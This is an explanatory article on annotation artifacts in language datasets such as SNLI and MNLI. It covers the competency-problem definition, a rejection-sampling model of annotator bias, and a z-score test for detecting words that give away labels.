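# Competency problems in language data: finding and removing the dataset artifacts that models learn as shortcuts

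## Background: language datasets, their labels and the cues in them

A dataset artifact is a simple property of a text that predicts the correct answer because of how people made the data. In one widely used collection of sentence pairs, the correct answer is almost always "contradiction" when the second sentence contains the word "nobody". A model trained on the collection can learn this rule and use it to score well without comparing the two sentences. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) coined the term "competency problem" for a task in which no single such property gives any information about the answer, and they argued that understanding language is such a task. On that view, every correlation between a single word and an answer in a language-understanding dataset is an artifact.

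### Training a classifier and testing it

A labelled text dataset is a list of examples, each pairing a text with a label, which is the answer a system should give. In sentiment analysis, the text might be a film review and the label "positive" or "negative". A classifier is a program that takes a text and outputs one label from a fixed set. Its builders train it instead of writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels on most of the training examples.

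BERT, a neural network from 2018, is the standard example of how builders avoid most of this work. Its makers first trained it on books and English Wikipedia without labels, largely by masking words and having the network predict them. Fine-tuning then turns the general network into a classifier for one task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) explains that the network's final output for a special marker in the input passes through one additional layer, which produces the prediction. According to *BERT* (2018), this tiny layer has K × H weights, where K is the number of labels and H the width of the network, and the experimenters made only three passes over the labelled examples of each task. Those examples alone define the task for the network. Nobody gives it a definition of "contradiction", so it can learn any rule that reproduces the labels.

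Researchers hold some examples back from training to check that a classifier works on texts outside its training set. Usually they collect one pool of examples and split it at random, so the training and test parts follow the same statistical distribution. The held-out part is then called an in-distribution test set. Researchers can use it to detect a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a rule that works because of a quirk in the whole pool, since both parts have the quirk.

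Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy dataset with stars only in the top right or bottom left corner and moons only in the other two. The network easily classified new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three would also fit any further images from the same source, so more of that data could not distinguish them. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives a medical example. If staff record patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a model can classify the recordings by room, and it will keep scoring well until someone tests it on recordings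 without that difference.

### Natural language inference, SNLI and MNLI

Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". The standard is looser than in logic, since a hypothesis counts as entailed if an ordinary reader of the premise would take it to be true. Researchers liked the task as a test of understanding because a system should need both sentences to answer, and relating their meanings involves negation, quantity, tense and a good deal of common knowledge.

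Before 2015, the hand-labelled datasets for NLI were small. Those from the main series of shared challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 pairs. The premises were captions from Flickr30k, a set of about 160,000 literal descriptions of some 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). This guaranteed equal numbers of each label. Having workers write about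 the same photo also mostly settled whether the premise and hypothesis referred to the same things. This matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences concern the same boat.

For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues then asked four more workers to choose a label. A label became official if at least three of the five people, including the original writer, agreed on it, which happened for 98% of these pairs. The test set and the development set (a second held-out set, used while building a model) have 10,000 pairs each, and no caption occurs in more than one part of the data. This separation prevents a model from scoring higher because it saw the same premises in training, but it doesn't remove the effect of the writers' habits, because the hypotheses in all three parts were written under the same instructions.

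SNLI is limited by its photo captions, which rarely express belief, obligation or the order of events. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore collected MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 commission. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. As in SNLI, the 387 annotators had to write one sentence that is definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect, though their prompts varied somewhat with the genre.

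### How the instruction leaves cues

A worker who writes three sentences about each of many captions will settle into routines. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argued in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the framing of the task influences what workers write, and named the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. The table compares the example that every SNLI worker read in the instructions with three hypotheses from the finished corpus.

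| Label | What the worker had to write | Instructions, for "Two dogs are running through a field." | SNLI, for "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | a caption that is definitely true | There are animals outdoors. | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Neutral | a caption that might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
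| Contradiction | a caption that is definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

To find such patterns across the corpus, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]. PMI is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as expected by chance, and it grows as the word becomes more concentrated in that label. Before computing PMI, they added 100 to every count so that rare words could not top the list.

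The easiest way to write a hypothesis that must be true is to remove detail from the premise. Entailed hypotheses often use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the premise mentions a dog, a guitar or a beach. Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and "man" or "woman" with "person". For hypotheses that might be true, they added details the caption could not confirm: a purpose, a cause ("because"), an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a superlative such as "favorite". For hypotheses that must be false, they used negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or words that contradict most captions. "Sleeping" is one such word, because Flickr captions mostly describe people doing things. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

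Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same vocabulary by computing the share of each word's occurrences under each label. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted in SNLI were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping", while 83% of the occurrences of "because" were in neutral hypotheses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports similar patterns for word pairs, with "nobody is" occurring only in contradictions and "going to" and "waiting for" strongly predicting the neutral label.

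Besides individual words, a hypothesis's length and its overlap with the premise can be cues. Workers can make a hypothesis neutral by adding detail, which lengthens it, or entailed by removing detail, which shortens it. So in SNLI, half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues also found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest, evidently because some workers just deleted words.

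The example about the dogs in the instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, all of which became typical of their labels. Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that the example primed the workers, but they did not test a different example for comparison. Priming cannot be the whole explanation, because negation became one of the strongest cues in the corpus even though the example contradiction, about pets on a couch, contains none. Negation was also a cue in MNLI, where the prompts and examples were different, so asking workers for a definitely false statement seems to be enough to produce it.

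Further evidence comes from datasets whose annotators judged sentences but didn't write them. Poliak and colleagues examined one called MPE, in which workers only labelled pairs that others had assembled. Of the ten words they list as most closely tied to contradiction in MPE, "boy" had the strongest link, at 67%, well below the 88% for "sleeping" in SNLI. But cues can still appear when annotators only judge sentences, or when a program produces them. In another of their ten datasets, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases. Bad replacements left some sentences ungrammatical, and these tended to have the label "not entailed".

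None of these cues is a labelling mistake. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool, and four more workers would confirm that label. SNLI and MNLI can therefore have high annotator agreement and still contain artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the artifacts to the distribution of the examples, which is skewed towards certain kinds of entailment, contradiction and neutral hypothesis, and checking pairs individually will not reveal that skew.

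### Features, artifacts, shortcuts and slices

A feature is a simple, checkable property of an input, usually the presence of a given word. An artifact is a statistically detectable correlation between a feature and the label, caused by how people made the dataset. A shortcut is a decision rule learned by a model that uses an artifact in place of the intended skill. Artifacts are properties of the data, so a dataset may contain many that a particular classifier has not learned to use. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their results, as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

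The broader term "spurious correlation" covers any correlation between a feature and a label that a model should not rely on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt and partner institutes, sorts these correlations by origin, using bird photographs as its example. If only the pictures of waterbirds have a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature and label is "sampling-induced", because it comes from how the pictures were gathered. Waterbirds also appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, and this correlation is "world-induced", because even a fair sample of the world would contain it. Whether it is spurious depends on the task, since someone who wanted to classify birds by habitat would need the background.

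A slice is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as all the pairs that contain a negation. In the development data of MNLI, this slice makes up 31% of the examples, and 48% of those are contradictions, compared with the third that an even split among the labels would give. The contradictions are the slice's usual-label examples, meaning that their label is the one that most often accompanies the feature in training. The entailments and neutral pairs are its unusual-label examples. Williams and colleagues tested three neural networks on the slice, and each scored two or three percentage points higher there than on the corpus as a whole. They suspected that the networks were using negation to predict contradiction, which would have raised the networks' scores on this in-distribution test.

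### From annotation artifacts to the question of 2021

The two studies of 2018 made the problem hard to ignore by showing that a classifier given only the hypothesis could find the right label far more often than chance. In the experiment by Gururangan and colleagues, such a classifier did almost as well on MNLI's mismatched genres, which are absent from the training data, as on the matched ones, so the cues depended on the instructions given to annotators rather than on the subject matter. Similar reports followed for other tasks. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) lists several, including fact-checking data in which the verdict can be predicted from the claim alone, and questions meant to require several steps of reasoning that a system can answer in one. Some papers introducing new datasets, such as *SEA-NLI* (2026) on Southeast Asian cultures, now include the hypothesis-only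 check.

The problem was easy to see in NLI without a theory, because the label describes a relation between two sentences and the word "cat" in one of them should not predict it. Some cases were less clear. Poliak and colleagues studied a dataset with hypotheses of the form "X was sentient", where a model given only the hypothesis correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". The model had learned something true about experts and campaigns, which Poliak and colleagues would not call strictly wrong. The word "animal" is also associated with entailment in SNLI, partly because a dog is an animal, a fact that a competent system should have learned.

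In sentiment analysis, film reviews containing the word "amazing" are mostly positive. This correlation comes from how people write about films they like, not from annotators' habits. Gardner and colleagues used this example to ask what makes a correlation spurious rather than just predictive, which earlier work had not specified. They argued that in a language-understanding task, all correlations between single features and labels are spurious. This includes the correlation for "amazing", because the word can also appear under a negation or in sarcasm, and a competent reader takes the context into account.

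Other machine learning researchers use different tests for whether a correlation is spurious, often without saying so. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with a close reading of 65 papers and found that very few defined "spurious" in causal terms, as statisticians do. The papers objected to a correlation on one of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. A correlation can be objectionable on one ground but not another. For example, the correlation between "amazing" and praise will generalise to any new batch of ordinary film reviews, and Gardner and colleagues grant that a system for sorting such reviews may as well use it. They still count it as spurious because they want to measure whether a machine understands how people express sentiment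 in language.

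## The competency assumption and how biased collection breaks it

### What the definition requires

Gardner and colleagues represent a text as a list of features x_1, x_2 and so on, each recording whether a certain word is present. Write |Y| for the number of possible labels. A task is a competency problem if every single feature x_i and every label y satisfy

p(y | x_i) = 1/|Y|

The left-hand side is the share of texts with label y among all texts that contain the feature. It must be 1/2 when there are two labels and 1/3 in NLI, which has three, so someone who knew only that a hypothesis contained "nobody" could predict the label no better than chance. The condition applies to one feature at a time, so the whole text can still determine the label. All the information about the label then comes from how the features combine.

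*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a tiny sentiment dataset that meets the condition. Its four texts are "very good" and "not bad", labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label.

| Word | Positive text | Negative text | p(positive given the word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | very good | very bad | 1/2 |
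| not | not bad | not good | 1/2 |
| good | very good | not good | 1/2 |
| bad | not bad | very bad | 1/2 |

A single word doesn't determine the label, but the two words of a text together do. A classifier that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores cannot get all four texts right. The two positive texts together contain each of the four words once, and so do the two negative texts, so both pairs have the same total score. The positive pair would need a higher total for every text to be classified correctly. To get all four right, a classifier has to let "not" change what the next word contributes.

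A model could also memorise the four pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a model that has memorised "very good" as positive will get "not very good" wrong. They see this as a weakness of balancing as a remedy, because balancing single words removes one-word shortcuts but leaves longer ones.

### Why "amazing" should give nothing away

Gardner and colleagues generalise from the word "amazing" in film reviews. They conclude that no word on its own should give information about the label, because negation, metaphor and sarcasm can change what any word contributes.

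The argument has two steps. The first is that context can reverse a word's effect, so the word alone does not settle the label. This doesn't imply an even split, since 90% of the reviews containing "amazing" could still be positive. The second step, requiring an even split, depends on the aim of measuring understanding. If 90% of those reviews were positive, a program that only looked for the word would be right about nine in ten of them, and a test built from such reviews would barely separate it from a competent reader. With an even split, the program would be right half the time. So the formula describes the data that a test of competence ought to have, and real film reviews don't satisfy it. Schwartz and Stanovsky are among those who reject the second step, because they think a good reader needs default meanings to fall back on.

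### How discarding examples creates an artifact

Gardner and colleagues asked what happens when an annotator with a slight preference draws examples from an ideal source that satisfies the competency assumption. Their model has two labels, 1 and 0, and a feature that the annotator associates with label 1. When the annotator draws an example with the feature and label 0, they discard it with probability r and draw again. Every example they don't discard goes into the dataset. This procedure is called rejection sampling, and r is the rejection probability.

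Take 200 draws that contain the feature. Because the source is unbiased, about 100 of them have label 1 and 100 have label 0. The annotator keeps all of the first hundred and 100(1 − r) of the second. Writing p_b for probabilities in the biased dataset, the share with label 1 is

p_b(y = 1 | x_i) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0, the share is 1/2, as the competency assumption requires. An annotator who discards one mismatched example in ten (r = 0.1) keeps 100 matching and 90 mismatched examples, so the share is 100/190, or 0.526. With r = 0.5, the annotator keeps 100 and 50, and the share rises to 0.667. With r = 1, the annotator discards every mismatched example, and the feature predicts the label perfectly. The annotator never rejects examples without the feature, so their labels stay evenly split and only the word's presence becomes informative.

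SNLI workers wrote a sentence for a given label rather than drawing finished pairs and rejecting some, but the same formula applies. Suppose that workers would naturally use a word in the same share f of their sentences under either label, but replace it with probability r when it seems wrong for the label they were given. The word then appears in a share f of the sentences for the label it fits and f(1 − r) of those for the other. If the two labels are equally common, the proportion of sentences containing the word that have the label it fits is again 1/(2 − r).

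For three labels, with the same bias against both wrong ones, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2r). Solving for r gives a rough idea of how strong the habits in SNLI were. "Sleeping" was labeled contradiction in 88% of the cases that Poliak and colleagues counted, which corresponds to an r of about 0.93. For "nobody", all 52 cases were contradictions, so the estimate is 1.

### What a larger dataset changes

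Collecting more examples does not cure this bias. Let n be the number of examples in the dataset that contain the feature. Each of them has the usual label with probability p = 1/(2 − r), and the unusual one with probability 1 − p = (1 − r)/(2 − r). The observed share of usual labels therefore has mean p, whatever n is. For independent examples its variance is p(1 − p)/n, which works out as

(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

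Only the variance depends on n. The table gives the range within two standard deviations of the mean, where about 95% of datasets collected this way would fall.

| Examples with the feature | r = 0 (mean 0.500) | r = 0.1 (mean 0.526) | r = 0.5 (mean 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.400 to 0.600 | 0.426 to 0.626 | 0.572 to 0.761 |
| 1,000 | 0.468 to 0.532 | 0.495 to 0.558 | 0.637 to 0.696 |
| 10,000 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.516 to 0.536 | 0.657 to 0.676 |

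An annotator with no bias could easily produce an observed share of 0.55 in 100 examples, but with 10,000 examples, even the mild bias of r = 0.1 produces a share clearly outside the range expected without bias. A significance test for artifacts uses this gap to detect bias.

Gardner and colleagues claim that realistic datasets deviate more and more from the competency assumption as they grow. In their model, a larger dataset has more words whose bias can be told apart from chance, but the correlation for any given word is as strong in a small dataset as in a large one, apart from noise. Consistent with this, they found far fewer words with a detectable deviation in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole corpus. The claim is easy to misread as saying that the correlations themselves get stronger. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, summarises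 the work as showing that annotation biases make spurious correlations "more pronounced as datasets scale".

Small datasets also have many words that appear mostly with one label, judging by the wide ranges in the first row. But a correlation that arose by chance in the training examples can't be expected to recur in the held-out ones, so a model that relied on it would lose accuracy on an in-distribution test set. Collection bias skews the training and test sets in the same direction, so relying on it raises the model's test accuracy.

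### What the rejection probability leaves out

The model reduces everything an annotator does to one number per feature, so it can't represent why an annotator chooses a particular word or why one annotator chooses it more often than another.

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for the causes of biased collection in the psychology of mental shortcuts. They had 73 Mechanical Turk workers read short Wikipedia passages and write 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about them, while software logged keystrokes and time. They measured signs of three habits known from laboratory studies. The first was satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, which they inferred from short working times and short questions. The second was availability, or using whatever comes to mind first. Its signs were typing the correct answer before the wrong ones and taking the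 correct answer from the passage's first or last sentence. The third was representativeness, and its signs were repeatedly reusing a phrasing that had worked before and copying text from the passage.

Among the 49 workers who took the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, those with more of these signs tended to do worse. Workers with more of the signs also wrote questions that were easier for models that were not given the passage, or that just picked the option with the most words in common with it. Malaviya and colleagues say they cannot establish whether any given worker used a given shortcut, since a worker may think for a long time and still write a short question.

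The results of Malaviya and colleagues suggest that r is too simple in three ways. First, it differs between people, though most workers showed signs of at least one shortcut. Second, it doesn't act on each word independently, as the derivation assumes, because a worker who copies a phrase or reuses a template brings in several words at once. Third, writers choose from a supply of sentences that is already skewed towards what they can readily recall. A value of r can describe the combined result of these effects, but a dataset's designer can't tell from it what to change. Malaviya and colleagues also tested some obvious candidates, and found that the use of shortcuts was unrelated to the length of the passage, the number of names in it or the number of questions a worker had already written.

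### When more annotators help

Hiring more annotators should dilute bias that comes from individual habits. Gardner and colleagues extend their model to this case by giving each annotator separate rejection probabilities, which can work against either label. Suppose two annotators each draw 100 positive and 100 negative examples containing a word. If the first discards half of the negatives and the second discards half of the positives, their combined data has 150 examples of each label.

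Pooling annotators dilutes a bias even when no one in the group has the opposite bias. If one annotator in a group of k has r = 0.5 for some word, the others have no bias about it, and all contribute equally, the pooled share is k/(2k − 0.5). This share is 0.667 for one annotator, 0.513 for ten and 0.501 for a hundred. But if all hundred have the same bias, the share is 0.667 again. So the number of annotators matters only to the extent that their biases are uncorrelated.

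Pooling hides a personal habit in the overall word counts, but the habit remains in that person's own examples, where a model that can recognise the writer can still use it. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether this happens, using three datasets for which they knew who had written each example: MNLI, OpenBookQA (multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). A small group of workers had written most of the examples in all three, and the imbalance was greatest in the two question-answering sets.

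Geva and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT with and without an annotator ID in the input. They then split the data so that no annotator appeared in both the training and test sets. In one version, five less prolific annotators supplied the test examples, and Geva and colleagues compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five such groups in each dataset.

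| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without the code (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Change with unseen annotators (points, five groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI (matched) | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Telling the model who the annotator was raised accuracy on every dataset, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify the annotator from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained it to recognize examples written by each dataset's five most productive workers and measured its performance with F1, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and equals 1 for a perfect result. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA workers, 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of OpenBookQA,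 and below 0.5 for the MNLI workers.

On questions from unseen annotators, accuracy in OpenBookQA fell by a wide margin for all five groups. Each test set had only about 40 to 130 questions, but noise is unlikely to have lowered all five scores. In CommonsenseQA the differences were mostly smaller than their own standard deviations, so they are weak evidence. A lower score may also mean only that some people write harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing the same number of other examples to keep its size constant. Questions that were simply harder should stay hard after this change. But in both question-answering datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators with only a few of their examples in training. On MNLI it hardly changed,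 which suggests that the differences there mostly reflected difficulty.

MNLI had the most annotators, with the work spread most evenly among them, and it showed the weakest personal bias. That fits the dilution argument, but MNLI is also more than thirty times larger than either of the other datasets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dilution from the effect of size.

Malaviya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own questions. They report replicating the earlier finding, but their figures give it little support. In six of seven comparisons, models trained on a random set of annotators and tested on the rest scored within a point of models trained on a random mixture, and in the seventh they did better. When the training examples came from the workers with the strongest signs of shortcuts, accuracy was about three points lower than with randomly chosen annotators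 for five of the seven measures. These results suggest that which annotators a model is trained on matters more than whether the test annotators are among them.

### Habits that annotators share

About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, yet the word "nobody" still predicts the contradiction label. Adding more workers would not have changed this, because annotators shared the habit behind it. Gardner and colleagues name three likely sources of correlated bias: attitudes common in a society, how often people use particular words, and priming by instructions that every annotator reads.

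Instructions to workers are the easiest source of collection bias to study. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the sample questions in the instructions of 14 language-understanding datasets with what workers wrote. The most frequent word pattern in each dataset's samples covered, on average, 73% of the samples and 61% of the collected examples. In Quoref, a dataset meant to test whether a system can track who or what a text refers to, the pattern was "What is the name" and close variants. It accounted for 36% of the samples and nearly 60% of the data, so the workers had amplified it.

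Samples and data could match because both reflect the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues tested this by collecting questions with and without samples, a comparison missing from the study of SNLI's instructions. Their ten participants, all graduate students in language processing, began 68% of their questions about duration with "how long" when given samples and 38% when not. For Quoref's pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the effect is large in both tasks. The 38% also shows how often writers choose the same opening without samples.

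A common question pattern may accompany every answer equally often, so it is an artifact only if it occurs more often with a particular label, as purpose clauses in SNLI do with "neutral". Parmar and colleagues establish only how a pattern can become common in the first place: workers who have never met can make the same choices because they read the same instructions.

Many of the artifacts in crowd workers' hypotheses also appear in hypotheses written by language models. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. "Outdoors" was a sign of entailment in all three sets, while "sleeping" and "cat" pointed to contradiction in the Llama 2 and GPT-4 sets. Of the Llama 2 hypotheses containing "catch", a word from the instructions'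 neutral example, 95% were labelled neutral. One repeated phrase was particular to GPT-4, which used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs.

GPT-4's habits were similar enough to human writers' that a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses also worked on GPT-4's. Proebsting and Poliak trained a BERT classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises, and it correctly labelled 72% of new SNLI hypotheses and 88% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have seen SNLI during training, but Proebsting and Poliak found little word overlap between the two sets of hypotheses and concluded from reading thousands of them that the models were not paraphrasing the originals. Replacing the human writers while keeping the instructions made the cues stronger.

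Different models can also make the same choices. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues are sceptical of broader claims that all models write alike. Time was among the least varied of their twelve topics, and without a human comparison, we don't know how many people would also have said "river". But for this prompt, a dataset designer using all 15 models would have gained much less variety than they might have expected.

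Human annotation is affected too, because workers can use the same models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran a summarisation task on Mechanical Turk and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is unusually convenient to hand over to a model, and they do not claim the figure holds elsewhere. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) notes that crowdsourcing assumes diverse and independent human contributions, an assumption that such use undermines. In the rejection model, a hundred workers who paste in one system's answers have nearly the same rejection probabilities.

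Several proposals try to reduce the correlation between annotators rather than increase their number. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or giving them randomly chosen words to include. Parmar and colleagues propose showing each worker a different random selection of sample questions from a growing pool, so that any remaining priming differs between workers. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets. This leaves personal habits in the training data but prevents a model from raising its test score by learning them. It doesn't address habits that both groups of writers share, such as their use of "nobody".

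## A statistical test for single-feature artifacts

Gardner and colleagues used their model of biased collection to derive a test that anyone can run on the word counts of a labelled dataset. The null hypothesis is that r = 0 for a given word, meaning that its occurrences split evenly among the labels, apart from chance variation. If one label's share is too large to be plausibly due to chance, they call the word an artifact.

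### From word counts to a z-score

For one word and one label, the procedure has four steps:

1. Count the word's occurrences in the dataset, n.
2. Compute p̂, the share of those occurrences that have the label.
3. Compute z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n), where p0 is the share expected without bias (1/2 for two labels, 1/3 for three).
4. Compare z with a cut-off that depends on how many words the dataset contains.

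The denominator in step 3 is the standard deviation of p̂ for an unbiased word, so z is how many standard deviations the observed share is above p0. Only high values of z count as evidence of an artifact, because an annotator who discards mismatched examples can only raise the share of the label they favour.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* that 2,368 of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" are labeled contradiction, so p̂ = 2,368/2,381 = 0.995. With n = 2,381 and p0 = 1/3, the standard deviation is √(0.222/2,381) = 0.0097, and z is about 68.

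A single test at the 1% significance level needs z above 2.33. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so about 280 of them would pass that cut-off by luck even if no annotator had any bias. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each word's chance of a false alarm must then be below 0.01/28,000, or about 1 in 2.8 million, which corresponds to z = 4.96. Since each word has three possible labels, one could argue for 84,000 tests instead, but that would raise the cut-off only to 5.17.

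With three labels, a cut-off of 4.96 means that a word counts as an artifact when

p̂ > 1/3 + 2.34/√n

A word with 100 occurrences needs a share of about 0.57, while a word with 10,000 needs only 0.357. The second share amounts to 3,570 occurrences with one label, compared with 3,333 under an even split.

The formula treats p̂ as normally distributed, which is inaccurate for rare words. Under the formula, a word that always has the same label reaches significance at 13 occurrences, but an exact calculation requires 14. *CKBP v2* (2023), an evaluation set for commonsense knowledge, avoids the problem by ignoring words with fewer than 20 occurrences. It also sets p0 to each label's overall share of the data rather than to an even split. If only a fifth of all examples were positive, a p0 of 1/2 would make nearly every common word look like a sign of the negative label. With these settings,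 the test found 83 artifacts among 3,852 words.

### How many occurrences reveal a bias

The cut-off can be translated back into the rejection probability r. With two labels, the expected share is 1/(2 − r), which exceeds 1/2 by r/(2(2 − r)). The cut-off exceeds 1/2 by z/(2√n). The two are equal when

n = (z(2 − r)/r)²

With this many occurrences, the observed share falls below the cut-off by chance about half the time, so reliable detection requires more of them. The table uses the same cut-off of 4.96.

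| Rejection probability r | Expected share | Occurrences for an even chance of detection | Occurrences for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | about 220 | about 340 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | about 8,900 | about 14,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | about 970,000 | about 1.5 million |

A word that the test does not flag may therefore still be biased. For a word that occurs 1,000 times, the test has at least a 50% chance of detecting a bias only if r is at least 0.27, and most words in a corpus occur fewer than 1,000 times.

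### Why pointwise mutual information misses common words

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). When the labels are balanced, PMI depends only on p̂, not on how often a word occurs. They added 100 to every count, which lowers the ranking of rare words but does little to raise that of a common word with a slight skew. The table compares "nobody" with three invented words in a three-label dataset, using natural logarithms.

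| Word | Occurrences | Share of its commonest label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 to each count | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen once | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Rare, strongly skewed | 50 | 70% | 0.74 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 1.09 | 1.02 | 68.4 |
| Common, slightly skewed | 50,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 12.6 |

Even the adjusted PMI ranks the rare word above the common one, while z reverses their order. The two measures have a simple relationship. For three balanced labels,

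z = √(n/2) × (e^PMI − 1)

so z combines the strength of the association with the amount of evidence for it. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) derives nearly the same relationship for a different problem, deciding which neighbouring symbols to merge when splitting text into units for a language model.

PMI is suited to finding words that a model could use as a near-certain rule, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. For finding every word whose labels deviate from an even split, z is better. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses a compromise between the two, multiplying the association by the logarithm of the frequency because multiplying by the frequency itself favoured common terms too much.

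### Results for SNLI and for prepositional phrases

Gardner and colleagues computed z for every word in SNLI, after removing punctuation and splitting the text at spaces. They found many more deviations from the competency assumption than a PMI ranking would suggest. For the neutral label, the two words with the highest z were "for" and "to". For entailment, "there" ranked first and "near" fifth. These words are much less skewed toward one label than "nobody" is, but they are so common that chance cannot explain the skew. "To" and "for" are probably skewed because neutral hypotheses often contain purpose clauses, and "there" because of the entailment example in the instructions.

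Serrano and colleagues listed the 50 words with the highest z for each SNLI label, leaving out such function words because their frequency alone gives them high scores. The remaining words still show habits that a short PMI list doesn't. "Man" and "woman" are on the contradiction list, while entailments use the vaguer "person". The neutral list has "wife", "husband", "mother", "brothers", "sisters" and "siblings". A caption seldom establishes that two people are related, so a family tie is an easy detail to add when a hypothesis only has to be possible.

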